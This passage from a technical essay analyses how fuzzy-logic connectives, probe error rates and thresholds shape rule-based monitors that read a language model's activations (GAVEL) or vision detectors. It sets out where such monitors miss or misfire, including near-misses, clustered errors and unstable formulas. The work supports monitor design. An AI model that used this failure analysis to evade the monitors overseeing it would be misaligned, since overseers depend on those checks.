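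In his reply to the critics, Elkan suggests a way to connect degrees of truth with probabilities. The degree to which a height of 1.80 metres is "tall" could be the probability that people would label it tall. If six of ten annotators call a borderline message a threat, a probe should likewise learn to give it 0.60, even though the annotators have read every word. But such scores still combine like probabilities, so the scores for two labels don't determine the score for both together. If five of the ten annotators say that the message is about tax, anywhere from one to five could have applied both labels. To get real degrees of truth, an engineer would have to train the probe on graded ratings, such as answers to "how threatening is this, from 0 to 10?"

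### Three fuzzy logics

A fuzzy AND is called a t-norm if it has four properties, which van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, list as follows. For a function T of two truth values,

- the order does not matter: T(a, b) = T(b, a);
- the grouping does not matter: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c);
- raising an input never lowers the result;
- a fully true statement changes nothing: T(1, a) = a.

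The matching OR is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), which follows the two-valued law that "A or B" means "A and B are not both false".

There are two common ways to define IF A THEN B. The first computes (NOT A) OR B, as in two-valued logic. The second, the residuated IF-THEN, is the largest value x for which T(a, x) is no greater than b, where T is the t-norm and a and b are the truth values of A and B. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes the residuated version as the standard choice in logics built on t-norms.

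| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | min(a, b) | a × b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| a OR b | max(a, b) | a + b − a × b | min(1, a + b) |
| IF a THEN b, from NOT and OR | max(1 − a, b) | 1 − a + a × b | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| IF a THEN b, residuated | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b / a | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

Suppose that at one pixel of a photograph the arm probe gives 0.60 and the detector gives 0.45 for "person". The rule is "if there is an arm, there is a person", with the IF-THEN built from NOT and OR:

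| Logic | Truth value of the rule | Violation score | Alarm at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued, atoms cut at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Gödel | max(0.40, 0.45) = 0.45 | 0.55 | yes |
| Product | 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67 | 0.33 | no |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.15 | no |

The same two readings lead to an alarm in two of the logics and to silence in the others.

### What two probabilities leave open

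The violation score in this example is the value of "arm AND NOT person", with inputs 0.60 and 0.55. If these are calibrated probabilities, how likely is a violation?

Among 100 pixels that all have this pair of scores, an arm is present at 60 and a person is absent at 55. Since 60 + 55 = 115, at least 15 pixels must have an arm and no person. At most 55 can, because a person is absent at only 55. The chance of a violation therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.55, and the two scores cannot narrow it further.

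In general, for any two events,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A AND B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit holds because A AND B cannot happen without A or without B. The lower limit follows from P(A OR B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A AND B), since P(A OR B) cannot exceed 1. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The lower is the Łukasiewicz AND, and the upper is the Gödel AND. The product gives the right probability if the two events are independent. In that case, 60% of the 55 pixels without a person, or 33, have an arm.

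Choosing a connective therefore means assuming how often two concepts occur together. The right assumption varies from rule to rule, so a monitor that uses one connective for all its rules will be wrong about some of them. Arms are attached to people, so "arm" and "no person" should coincide about as rarely as their individual probabilities allow, which favours Łukasiewicz. If most of a chatbot's threats come from tax scams, "threat" and "taxation" will coincide often, which favours Gödel.

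For the arm rule, even 0.15 is too high. An arm hardly ever occurs without a person, so the true figure should be close to 0. The two scores therefore cannot both be right about the same 100 pixels. The smallest error that could explain the conflict is 0.15, which makes it a useful measure for a consistency check.

Both readings can nevertheless pass an ordinary calibration test. The test checks each reading separately, so it requires only that 60% of all pixels where the arm probe gives 0.60 have an arm, and that 45% of all pixels where the detector gives 0.45 have a person. Pixels with both scores are a small part of each group, and the rates among them may be quite different. The Fréchet bounds apply only if the scores are calibrated for pixels with both scores, which an operator would have to test separately.

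A Łukasiewicz violation score of 0 means only that the predicted probabilities are compatible with a rule that is never broken. *NASP-T* (2025), a classifier for aviation safety reports, uses Łukasiewicz logic during training for rules such as "an engine failure leads to an emergency landing". Its violation score is max(0, p_a − p_b), where p_a is the predicted probability of the condition and p_b that of the consequence. If both are 0.5, the score is 0, but half the reports might still describe an engine failure without an emergency landing, and the other half a landing without a failure.

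For OR, the roles swap. The probability of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two probabilities, which is Gödel's answer, and at most their sum, which is Łukasiewicz's. In a rule that mixes AND with OR, none of the three logics need give either limit. Take GAVEL's phishing rule, "creating content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)", with 0.80 for creating content and 0.30 for each of the others:

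| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability | 0.10 |
| Gödel | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.53 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 |
| Highest possible probability | 0.80 |

The probability is lowest if the three alternatives always occur together and overlap with "creating content" as little as possible. It is highest if they never occur together and "creating content" always occurs with one of them. Gödel logic gave the highest fuzzy score for the arm rule but gives the lowest here. An operator who chooses it as the cautious option can therefore get the opposite result, depending on the form of the rule.

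### Can truth values stand in for probabilities?

The computer scientist Charles Elkan started the dispute with a theorem. He assumed that AND is the minimum, OR the maximum and NOT a equal to 1 − a, and that logically equivalent statements have equal truth values. Then he took two ways of writing "if A then B":

NOT (A AND NOT B) and B OR (NOT A AND NOT B).

With A at 0 and B at 0.5, the left formula gives 1 and the right one gives 0.5. Elkan proved that if the two formulas must always agree, fuzzy logic reduces to two-valued logic.

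Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that this equivalence belongs to two-valued logic and that fuzzy logic had never included it. This is a good defence for degrees of truth. A man of 1.75 metres can be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, and it isn't absurd to give "tall and not tall" the value 0.5, though it would be for "alive and dead". But the defence doesn't cover monitors whose scores are probabilities, and the same three authors insist that uncertainty about yes-or-no statements needs different rules. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, also rejects Elkan's argument, but adds that its failure is no reason to use fuzzy logic, which supporters still have to justify.

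The theorem has a practical side, because people who edit rules rely on logical equivalence. In two-valued logic, "creating content AND (click OR provide)" means the same as "(creating content AND click) OR (creating content AND provide)". With 0.60 for creating content and 0.50 for each instruction, the scores are:

| Form of the rule | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND (B OR C) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
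| (A AND B) OR (A AND C) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

If the monitor raises an alarm at 0.5 or above, rewriting the rule turns the alarm on under the product connectives and off under the Łukasiewicz connectives. An auditor who read both versions of the rule would see no difference in policy.

Gödel logic passes this test. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) gives this as one of two ways in which Gödel logic is closer to classical logic. The other is that "A AND A" has the same value as A, whereas in product logic, repeating an atom with a score of 0.80 gives 0.64. This matters when two probes with different names measure nearly the same thing, as the probes for different areas of regulation did. Including both in a rule lowers the product score even though the conversation hasn't changed. But Gödel logic violates other classical laws. For example, "A OR NOT A" should always be true, but its value is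 0.5 when A is at 0.5.

Elkan's other main argument, which also applies to probes, uses the example of a watermelon. Suppose a watermelon is by definition red inside and green outside. The evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum gives 0.5 for "watermelon". Elkan thinks the answer should be higher, because the two observations support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets object that a probability model wouldn't go above 0.5 either, since a conjunction cannot be more likely than its less likely part.

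The objection is correct if the 0.5 already takes the green skin into account. If the 0.5 comes from a measurement that ignored the skin, seeing the skin should first raise it. The same can happen with probes. A threat probe might give 0.5 to an ambiguous sentence, and a high taxation score might make a real threat more likely. A fixed connective can't make that adjustment, but a model fitted to labelled combinations of concepts can, which may partly explain why the small trained network of Ascárate and colleagues beat fixed formulas on photographs and videos.

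### When Gödel logic is two-valued logic

For many rules, Gödel logic raises exactly the same alarms as two-valued logic. Let t be any threshold. Then

- min(a, b) ≥ t exactly when a ≥ t and b ≥ t, and
- max(a, b) ≥ t exactly when a ≥ t or b ≥ t.

The first line covers AND and the second covers OR. A longer rule nests these steps, so the same argument applies at each level, starting from the atoms. For any rule without NOT, computing the Gödel score and comparing it with t therefore gives the same verdict as comparing every atom with t and then applying two-valued logic.

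Switching a tax-scam monitor from two-valued to Gödel logic at the same threshold therefore does not change which alarms it raises. It only adds a score for ranking them. This equivalence fails for product conjunction. At a threshold of 0.5, two atoms at 0.60 are both true, but their product is 0.36, which is below the threshold.

With NOT, the equivalence holds only at a threshold of t = 0.5. The condition 1 − a ≥ t is the same as a ≤ 1 − t, so a Gödel monitor compares a negated atom's score a with 1 − t instead of t. In *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, Daniele and van Krieken (2025) prove the equivalence at this threshold for every formula built from AND, OR and NOT, as long as no score is exactly 0.5.

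Away from the midpoint, the monitors can give opposite verdicts. Let the arm score be 0.85 and the person score 0.60, which makes the Gödel violation score min(0.85, 0.40) = 0.40:

| Threshold for everything | Gödel | Two-valued |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | alarm | no alarm, because "person" is true |
| 0.8 | no alarm | alarm, because "person" is now false |

Raising the alarm threshold makes the Gödel monitor count fewer cases as violations, as an operator would expect. Schwalbe and colleagues appear to tie the cut-offs of their two-valued monitor to the same threshold, so raising it makes "arm" harder to satisfy but "no person" easier. This may put the two-valued monitor at a disadvantage when they search for the best threshold. A two-valued monitor with a separate cut-off for each atom, like GAVEL, avoids the problem.

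Gödel scores are also easy to explain. Because the calculation only selects the smaller or larger value, or subtracts from 1, the score always comes from a single atom. If threat is at 0.93 and taxation at 0.97, the score of 0.93 is the threat reading, and a log entry can name it. The drawback is that the other readings do not affect the score, so a threat at 0.60 gets the same score whether taxation is at 0.61 or 0.99.

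### GAVEL's geometric mean

GAVEL's alarms use two-valued logic, but Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for tuning a rule's sensitivity. For a rule that requires k concepts with probabilities p₁ to p_k, it is the geometric mean:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)^(1/k).

They write that this score "drops precipitously" if any one concept has a low probability. It does fall to 0 if one probability is exactly 0, but a low probability above 0 has much less effect, especially in a long rule. With one concept at 0.10 and all the others at 0.99, the scores are:

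| Concepts required | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a rule with four or five concepts would raise an alarm even when one of them is probably absent. With five, the alarm stops only when the missing concept's score falls below about 0.03. None of GAVEL's nine published rules joins more than three parts with AND, so the problem would mostly affect longer rules that people write later.

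The geometric mean is not a t-norm. A t-norm must satisfy T(1, a) = a, but the geometric mean of 1 and 0.25 is 0.5. A t-norm must also give the same result however its inputs are grouped, but combining 1 with 1 and then with 0.0625 gives 0.25, while combining 1 with 0.0625 and then with 1 gives 0.5. The result also cannot be the probability that all the concepts are present, because 0.63 is far above the Fréchet upper limit of 0.10.

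As a result, adding a condition to a rule can raise its score. Suppose a conversation scores 0.99 for taxation and 0.10 for threat, giving a tax-scam score of 0.31. If the operator narrows the rule by also requiring "posing as human", which scores 0.99, the rule becomes harder to satisfy, but its score rises to 0.46.

Taking the root of the product keeps long rules from scoring low just because they are long. Five concepts at 0.90 have a product of 0.59 but a geometric mean of 0.90. Their minimum is also 0.90, and it falls to 0.10 if one concept does.

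The near-perfect AUC values in the same appendix do not support the geometric mean in particular. For a rule with a fixed number of concepts, taking the root does not change how conversations are ranked, so the plain product would have exactly the same AUC. The formula is also defined only for the three of the nine rules that use AND alone. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not explain how they scored the other six, which contain an OR.

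### "There is" and "for all" over tokens and pixels

A rule such as "no threats" covers every token in a conversation, and the body-part rule covers every pixel in a picture. "There is a threat" is an OR over all the tokens, so each fuzzy logic has its own version. Some systems use the mean instead. Here are the results for a text of 500 tokens:

| Method for "there is a threat" | Every token at 0.01 | One token at 0.95, the rest at 0.01 |
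|---|---|---|
| Gödel: the maximum | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Product: 1 − (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − x₅₀₀) | 0.993 | 0.9997 |
| Łukasiewicz: the sum, up to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.012 |

Only the maximum separates the two texts clearly. The product's 0.993 would be correct if each token had an independent 1% chance of being a threat, but neighbouring tokens tend to be threatening or harmless together because they belong to the same sentence.

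GAVEL's record of which concepts have appeared on any token works like taking each concept's maximum score, because the highest score passes a threshold exactly when at least one score does. The result also depends on whether the monitor takes the maximum before or after combining the concepts. In the earlier two-sentence scam, the Gödel score is 0.93 if the monitor takes each concept's maximum first, but only 0.31 if it combines the concepts within each sentence first. The second calculation applies a different rule, which requires the threat and the tax to be in the same sentence.

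Schwalbe and colleagues use the mean for "all pixels satisfy the rule", but they warn that it breaks another familiar equivalence. Suppose 100 of a picture's 10,000 pixels belong to a suspicious region, and the rule has the truth value 0.5 at each of them. "Every pixel in the region satisfies the rule" then scores 0.5, but "for every pixel in the picture, if it is in the region, it satisfies the rule" scores 0.995, because the conditional counts as fully true at the other 9,900 pixels. Schwalbe and colleagues recommend averaging over only the region.

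They use the maximum for "there is" because it gives the lowest value of any fuzzy OR, which they consider the cautious choice for safety. Whether it is cautious depends on where "there is" appears. A low value for "there is a person near this pixel" makes a missed pedestrian easier to notice, but a low value for "there is a pixel that breaks the rule" makes an alarm less likely.

### What happened when researchers compared the logics

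Schwalbe and colleagues tested two-valued, product and Łukasiewicz logic on the body-part rule. For whole images, with uncalibrated probes, the results were:

| Detector and logic | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | F1 at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, two-valued | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| Mask R-CNN, product | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.466 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.462 |
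| EfficientDet, two-valued | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| EfficientDet, product | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.751 |
| EfficientDet, Łukasiewicz | 0.690 | 0.557 | 0.752 |

When each logic uses its best threshold, the choice of logic makes almost no difference. At an untuned threshold of 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic has nearly twice the F1 of two-valued logic on Mask R-CNN. The authors conclude that fuzzy logic is especially helpful when an operator has no data for choosing a threshold.

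The gap probably reflects how many alarms each logic raises. Suppose a region has no person box, and the arm probe gives 0.30, the wrist probe 0.20 and the other three 0.05 each. The violation score is 0 in two-valued logic, 0.30 in Gödel logic, 0.52 in product logic and 0.65 in Łukasiewicz logic, which adds up the weak readings. At a threshold of 0.5, only product and Łukasiewicz logic raise an alarm. More alarms improve F1 here because 0.5 is too high a threshold for this monitor. At 0.5, all three fuzzy logics have a lower F1 than a monitor that raises an alarm on every image (about 0.43 on Mask R-CNN and an estimated 0.74 on EfficientDet).

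The paper also reports that fuzzy logic is substantially better on F0.1, which mostly measures precision. This is true on Mask R-CNN, where its uncalibrated scores are 0.47 to 0.48, compared with 0.42 for two-valued logic. On EfficientDet, two-valued logic is marginally ahead, at 0.899 compared with 0.895 to 0.897 for fuzzy logic.

This comparison has no row for Gödel logic. For single pixels at a threshold of 0.5, Gödel and two-valued logic must raise the same alarms, apart from ties. For whole images they can differ, because the monitor averages the pixel scores before applying the threshold.

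Elkan would have expected similar results after tuning. He argued that in systems with short, simple chains of rules, engineers can adjust the numbers to make up for an arbitrary choice of connective. Chandrasekaran, another contributor to the debate, recalled an experiment with Mycin, an early program for medical diagnosis. Researchers made its certainty values much coarser, and it solved the same cases as well as before. The body-part monitor is also a simple system, with one rule and a tuned threshold. Its results are weaker evidence about a monitor that applies a single threshold to dozens of rules of different lengths.

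The choice of IF-THEN made a much clearer difference. In preliminary tests, the residuated version caused many false alarms where the scores were small. Suppose a patch of sky has an arm score of 0.02 and a person score of 0.01:

| Logic | Violation, IF-THEN from NOT and OR | Violation, residuated IF-THEN |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.01 | 0.01 |

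The person score is exactly 0 outside all the boxes, so any arm score above 0 there gives a residuated violation of 1 in both Gödel and product logic. Schwalbe and colleagues tried setting body-part scores below 0.005 to 0, but this was not enough, since a score of 0.006 still counted as a complete violation.

The residuated version of IF-THEN makes more sense for degrees of truth. It treats "if A then B" as fully true whenever B is at least as true as A, so "if A then A" is always fully true. With the other version, "if A then A" has a value of 0.5 in Gödel logic when A is 0.5. The two versions are the same in Łukasiewicz logic, so there is no need to choose.

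Much of the other research on fuzzy connectives concerns training, where rules help adjust a network's parameters. Van Krieken and colleagues found many common connectives highly unsuitable for this, and their best results came from combinations that no longer obey the usual logical laws. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) likewise reports that the residuated Gödel IF-THEN performs poorly in practice. These findings depend on how a connective's output changes with its inputs, because training uses those changes to adjust the parameters. A monitor uses only the output itself, so a connective that works well in training may be a bad choice for raising alarms, and vice versa.

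An operator can instead test several connectives on the monitor's own data. *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) runs the same rules about damaged pipes with three sets of connectives. The conversations worth reading are those where the connectives give different results. A person can check whether the concepts really occurred together in them, which the separate probe scores don't show.

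## How probe errors pass through a rule

Suppose a threat probe and a taxation probe each have a threshold that turns their scores into yes or no. Each probe detects its concept in 95% of the conversations that contain it and wrongly detects it in 5% of those that don't. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one probe doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

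| Conversation contains | Threat AND taxation fires | Threat OR taxation fires |
|---|---|---|
| both concepts | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% |
| only one | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 95.25% |
| neither | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |

The AND rarely raises a false alarm on conversations with neither concept, because both probes would have to misfire at once. False alarms are most likely on near-misses, which are harmless conversations that contain one of the two concepts, such as a question about a late tax return. The taxation probe correctly fires on nearly all near-misses about tax, so preventing a false alarm there depends almost entirely on the threat probe. The threat probe alone would raise a false alarm on 5% of them, and adding the taxation probe lowers that only to 4.75%.

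Suppose that, out of 100,000 conversations, 100 contain both concepts, 10,000 contain only one and 89,900 contain neither. The rule detects about 90 of the 100. It also raises about 225 false alarms on conversations with neither concept and 475 on those with only one, so only 11% of its alarms are correct. If the false alarm rate were 0.25% for both groups, 27% would be correct. To reach a false alarm rate of 0.1% on harmless tax conversations, an operator needs a threat probe that misfires on only about 0.1% of them.

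Rozenfeld and colleagues noticed that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations, and suggested that GAVEL's rules compensated "by acting as an ensemble". An ensemble combines several classifiers' predictions of the same thing, so correct predictions can outweigh a wrong one. The probes in an AND rule detect different concepts, and the rule fires only when all of them do. This filters out misfires on unrelated text, but if one probe misses its concept, the others can't compensate and the rule misses too. Detection falls to 86% with three atoms and 77% with five.

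When a rule joins concepts with OR, their probes' false alarms add up. GAVEL's rule for e-commerce scams accepts any of seven instructions to the user. If each instruction's probe independently misfires on 5% of conversations without that instruction, at least one will misfire on about 30% of conversations that contain none of the instructions.

NOT swaps the effects of a probe's two kinds of error, as in the earlier exemption "AND NOT fiction". If the fiction probe has the same error rates, the exemption lowers the tax-scam rule's false alarm rate on crime novels about threatening tax inspectors from about 90% to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.5%, but it also lowers the detection rate for real scams from 90% to 86%.

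### A limit that needs no independence

All these figures assume independent errors, which probes may not have. There is a cruder limit that holds however the errors are related. If every atom has the right value, so does the formula. A wrong verdict therefore requires at least one wrong atom, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the atoms' error rates:

P(verdict wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

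This holds for any two-valued formula, whatever its connectives.

Under a parallel theorem in probability logic, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. Suppes first proved the theorem and the philosopher Ernest Adams developed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). For a monitor, the premises are "the first atom is right", "the second atom is right" and so on, and the conclusion is "the verdict is right".

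Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add that if the conclusion depends on every premise, its uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With twenty such premises at 5% uncertainty each, the conclusion's uncertainty can reach 100%.

GAVEL's longest rule, for romance scams, has eleven atoms. It requires emotional engagement, at least one of eight others (the seven instruction atoms and the one for payment methods), and either building trust or posing as human. If each atom is wrong 2% of the time, the verdict is wrong at most 22% of the time (11 × 2%).

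The 2% is an assumed figure, and 22% is an upper limit because many single mistakes leave the verdict unchanged, such as a false "download" reading in a conversation that really contains "click". Some conversations come fairly close to that limit, such as a warm, supportive chat that contains emotional engagement and trust-building but no instruction or mention of payment. If errors are independent, at least one of the eight alternatives misfires in 15% of such chats, and the rule raises a false alarm in about 14%. GAVEL's measured false-alarm rate on harmless dialogues about romance was 1% or less, so its probes must have done better on those dialogues than this calculation assumes.

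The sum applies only to the group of conversations on which the atoms' error rates were measured. If scams make up 0.1% of traffic, a probe with a 2% error rate over all traffic could be wrong on every scam. To use the sum as a limit on the share of scams that a rule misses, an operator has to measure each probe's error rate on scams.

A conclusion can be safer if it doesn't depend on every premise. In an example by Adams and Levine, 629 of 1,000 people say in a telephone survey that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" is risky, because some of the reports are probably wrong. "At least 600 are Democrats" remains true even if 29 of the 629 are wrong. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, adding up these chances guarantees nothing about the first conclusion. A refined theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives less weight to premises that the conclusion can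 partly do without. It limits the uncertainty of the second conclusion to 629 × 1% / 30, or about 21%. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more wrong reports would be practically zero. How much extra probe readings help therefore depends heavily on whether their errors tend to occur together.

### Errors that probes share

Probes on the same model can go wrong together for several reasons. In GAVEL, one small recurrent network produces all 23 concept scores from the same joined layer activations. If the monitored model represents a sentence incorrectly, its activations are misleading for every concept. An unfamiliar style of text can also push many scores up or down together.

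At the extreme, two probes make all their mistakes on the same conversations:

| Rule and conversation | Rule fires, independent errors | Rule fires, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| AND, both concepts present | 90.25% | 95% |
| AND, neither present | 0.25% | 5% |
| OR, both present | 99.75% | 95% |
| OR, neither present | 9.75% | 5% |

With fully shared errors, both rules perform like a single probe. The AND loses its protection against misfires on unrelated text, and the OR loses its protection against misses. But the AND detects more, and the OR raises fewer false alarms. The AND's false alarm rate on near-misses can barely rise, because it was already 4.75% and cannot exceed 5%, the rate at which the absent concept's probe misfires.

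Partly shared errors can also make two probes misfire together much more often. If the correlation between their misfires is 0.5, both misfire on 2.6% of conversations that contain neither concept, about ten times the rate for independent errors.

An operator can use labelled conversations to check whether two probes tend to misfire together. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain neither concept and each probe misfires on 500 of them. If their errors were independent, both would misfire on about 25. If both actually misfire on 200, an AND rule on the two probes has a false alarm rate of 2% on these conversations, eight times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying the probes' separate rates.

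GAVEL's single-label training examples could also make the two probes miss different inputs instead of the same ones, because the network may learn to lower its threat score when it detects taxation. For an AND of two probes that each detect 95% of cases, this would reduce detection only from 90.25% with independent misses to 90% at worst.

### Scores that are slightly off

In monitors that use fuzzy logic, the size of an error matters as well as its frequency. Running the model with less precise numbers to save memory, or rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, might shift every score a little. Suppose each score moves by at most e.

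In Gödel logic, the result also moves by at most e, however long the formula is. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, use the inequality

|min(a₁, a₂) − min(b₁, b₂)| ≤ max(|a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|).

When two numbers change, their minimum changes by no more than the larger of the two changes. The same is true of their maximum, and 1 − a changes by exactly as much as a. Applying this to each connective in turn gives the same bound for the whole formula.

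Product and Łukasiewicz AND can add the errors up. Here every atom should score 1, but scores 0.95:

| Atoms joined by AND | Gödel error | Product error | Łukasiewicz error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Small errors can also add up in OR when the scores should be 0. In the romance rule's eight-way OR, eight scores of 0.05 give 0.05 in Gödel logic, 0.34 in product logic and 0.40 in Łukasiewicz logic. These are the bad cases, and in the middle of the range product logic can even shrink an error. For example, if two scores both fall by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.45, their product falls by 0.0475.

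Some other formulas have no such limit. One is the residuated Gödel IF-THEN, which caused false alarms on background pixels in the body-part monitor. When A's score a and B's score b are both 0.02, the rule "if A then B" is fully satisfied, but if a rises to 0.021, the violation score jumps from 0 to 0.98. The residuated product version has no such jump at a = b, but it is very sensitive when both scores are small.

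GAVEL's geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. Suppose a rule requires five concepts and four of them score 1. If the fifth concept's score rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the rule's score rises from 0.16 to 0.40, although the concept is almost certainly absent in both cases.

### The robustness theorem

The stability of Gödel logic is closely related to a result about temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to AND, OR and NOT. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) discuss the rule that if a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. They show two signals that both follow this rule, but one follows it so narrowly that a little noise would make it break the rule.

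Their method replaces each verdict with a margin, calculated as follows:

- An atom's value is the signal's distance from the point where the atom would change between true and false. It is positive if the atom is true and negative if it is false.
- AND and "always" take the minimum, and OR and "eventually" take the maximum.
- NOT changes the sign.

If the final value ε is not 0, every signal that stays less than |ε| away from the original at all times gets the same verdict. If ε is 0, there is no guarantee. The theorem also covers signals recorded at discrete steps, which suits a model that generates one token at a time.

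For a probe with a threshold of 0.5, the atom's value is the score minus 0.5. In the earlier two-sentence scam, threat peaked at 0.93 and taxation at 0.97, which gives values of 0.43 and 0.47. The rule takes the smaller, so the alarm would still be raised if every score moved by less than 0.43. In a harmless conversation where taxation peaks at 0.90 and threat at 0.46, the monitor raises no alarm, but the margin is only 0.04. An operator who logs margins can see that the second verdict is much closer to flipping and can send that conversation to a slower checker.

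Kapoor and colleagues describe a robotics monitor that compares camera images with reference images of an object that the robot has not grasped. The monitor counts the object as not grasped as long as the distance between them is at most 0.409. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor raises an alarm at the last frame. The robot has indeed grasped the object, but an error that lowered the last distance by 0.02 would have suppressed the alarm.

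A verdict can be secure even when its margin is small. Fainekos and Pappas describe a formula that is true of every possible signal but can still have a calculated margin of 0, because their calculation gives a lower bound on the real margin. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) extends this kind of result to random signals, showing that the error in the formula's value is at most a constant times the largest error in the signal over the relevant period.

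None of these results helps when a probe's reading is far off. Suppose a threat probe gives a politely worded threat 0.03 when it should give 0.95. The error is 0.92, and Gödel logic can pass all of it on to the rule. The margin doesn't reveal the error either, because it is calculated from the faulty reading, which makes the no-alarm verdict appear safe against any disturbance below 0.47. Wang and colleagues tested probes on new collections of harmful prompts. The probes missed most of the prompts, and their errors cannot all have been small deviations from an accurate reading.

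An operator can combine the two kinds of limit. Suppose each of the romance rule's eleven scores is within 0.1 of its correct value on 98% of conversations. By the sum bound, all eleven are within 0.1 on at least 78% of conversations, and on those the Gödel score is within 0.1 too. The combined limit doesn't bound the error on the remaining conversations, which make up at most 22%.

### Long conversations

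So far the error rates have been per conversation, but a probe takes a reading at every token. GAVEL counts a concept as present if it appears anywhere in the window, so one false reading is enough. With a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token and independent errors, the chance of at least one false reading in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

If errors are independent, a probe that misfires on one token in 10,000 has a 63% chance of misfiring at least once over 10,000 tokens. To keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 tokens, the probe could misfire on only about one token in 100,000.

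An AND protects less against false alarms as the conversation grows. In a 10,000-token conversation that contains neither threats nor tax, a probe that is wrong on one token in 10,000 has a 63% chance of misfiring at least once. The tax-scam rule, which needs both probes to fire, therefore has a 40% chance of a false alarm. If the rule required both concepts on the same token, that chance would be about one in 10,000.

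A shorter window lies between these extremes, and Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that shorter or adaptive windows may capture some behaviours better. If the two concepts had to appear within 100 tokens of each other, the false alarm rate for the same conversation would be about 2%. But the monitor would miss scams whose parts are further apart, such as a romance scam that builds trust for a long time before the first request for money. A shorter window also does not reduce false alarms on near-misses. In a conversation that is about tax throughout, the taxation atom is always true, so any false threat reading triggers the rule.

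Probe errors on neighbouring tokens are probably not independent. Suppose a probe misfires on 0.01% of tokens. If the errors were independent, about 9.5% of 1,000-token conversations would contain a false reading. If they always came in runs of ten, only about 1% would. If the probe misread either every token of a conversation or none, the figure would be 0.01%. The same per-token rate can therefore produce per-conversation rates that differ by a factor of about a thousand, so operators should measure the per-conversation rate directly.

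Waiting for more than one reading, as GATEWATCH's two-token option does, also helps less when errors cluster. With independent errors, requiring two readings lowers the false alarm rate over 1,000 tokens from 9.5% to about 0.5%. When errors come in runs of ten, the requirement doesn't lower the rate, because a single run is enough to meet it. The guarantee that Ferguson and colleagues prove for noisy readings would require at least eleven threat readings to rule out a single run as the cause.

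### Many rules at once

A monitor with several rules raises an alarm if any of them fires, so it adds one more OR. Nine rules with a false alarm rate of 1% each give a combined rate of at most 9%, or 8.6% if they are independent. With 100 independent rules at the same rate, it is 63%. Under the plan to share rules as security teams do, an organisation that adopts a large public collection also gets the false alarms of every rule in it.

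Rules that share atoms are not independent. Suppose a user asks for an article on the history of gay rights within an ethnic minority. In GAVEL's vocabulary, "creating content", "LGBTQ+" and "ethnoracial identity" are all present. A single false positive for hate speech then sets off both the anti-LGBTQ rule and the racist-content rule. A reviewer might think the two alarms confirm each other, although both come from the same error.

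Shared atoms also make the sum bound tighter. GAVEL's nine rules contain 42 atoms, counting repeats, and at 2% each their error rates sum to 84%. But the rules use only 23 different concepts. If all 23 readings are right, all nine verdicts are right, so the chance of at least one wrong verdict is at most 46%. Adding rules that use the same 23 concepts cannot raise that limit, though it may bring the actual error rate closer to it. A rule that needs a new probe raises the limit by that probe's error rate.

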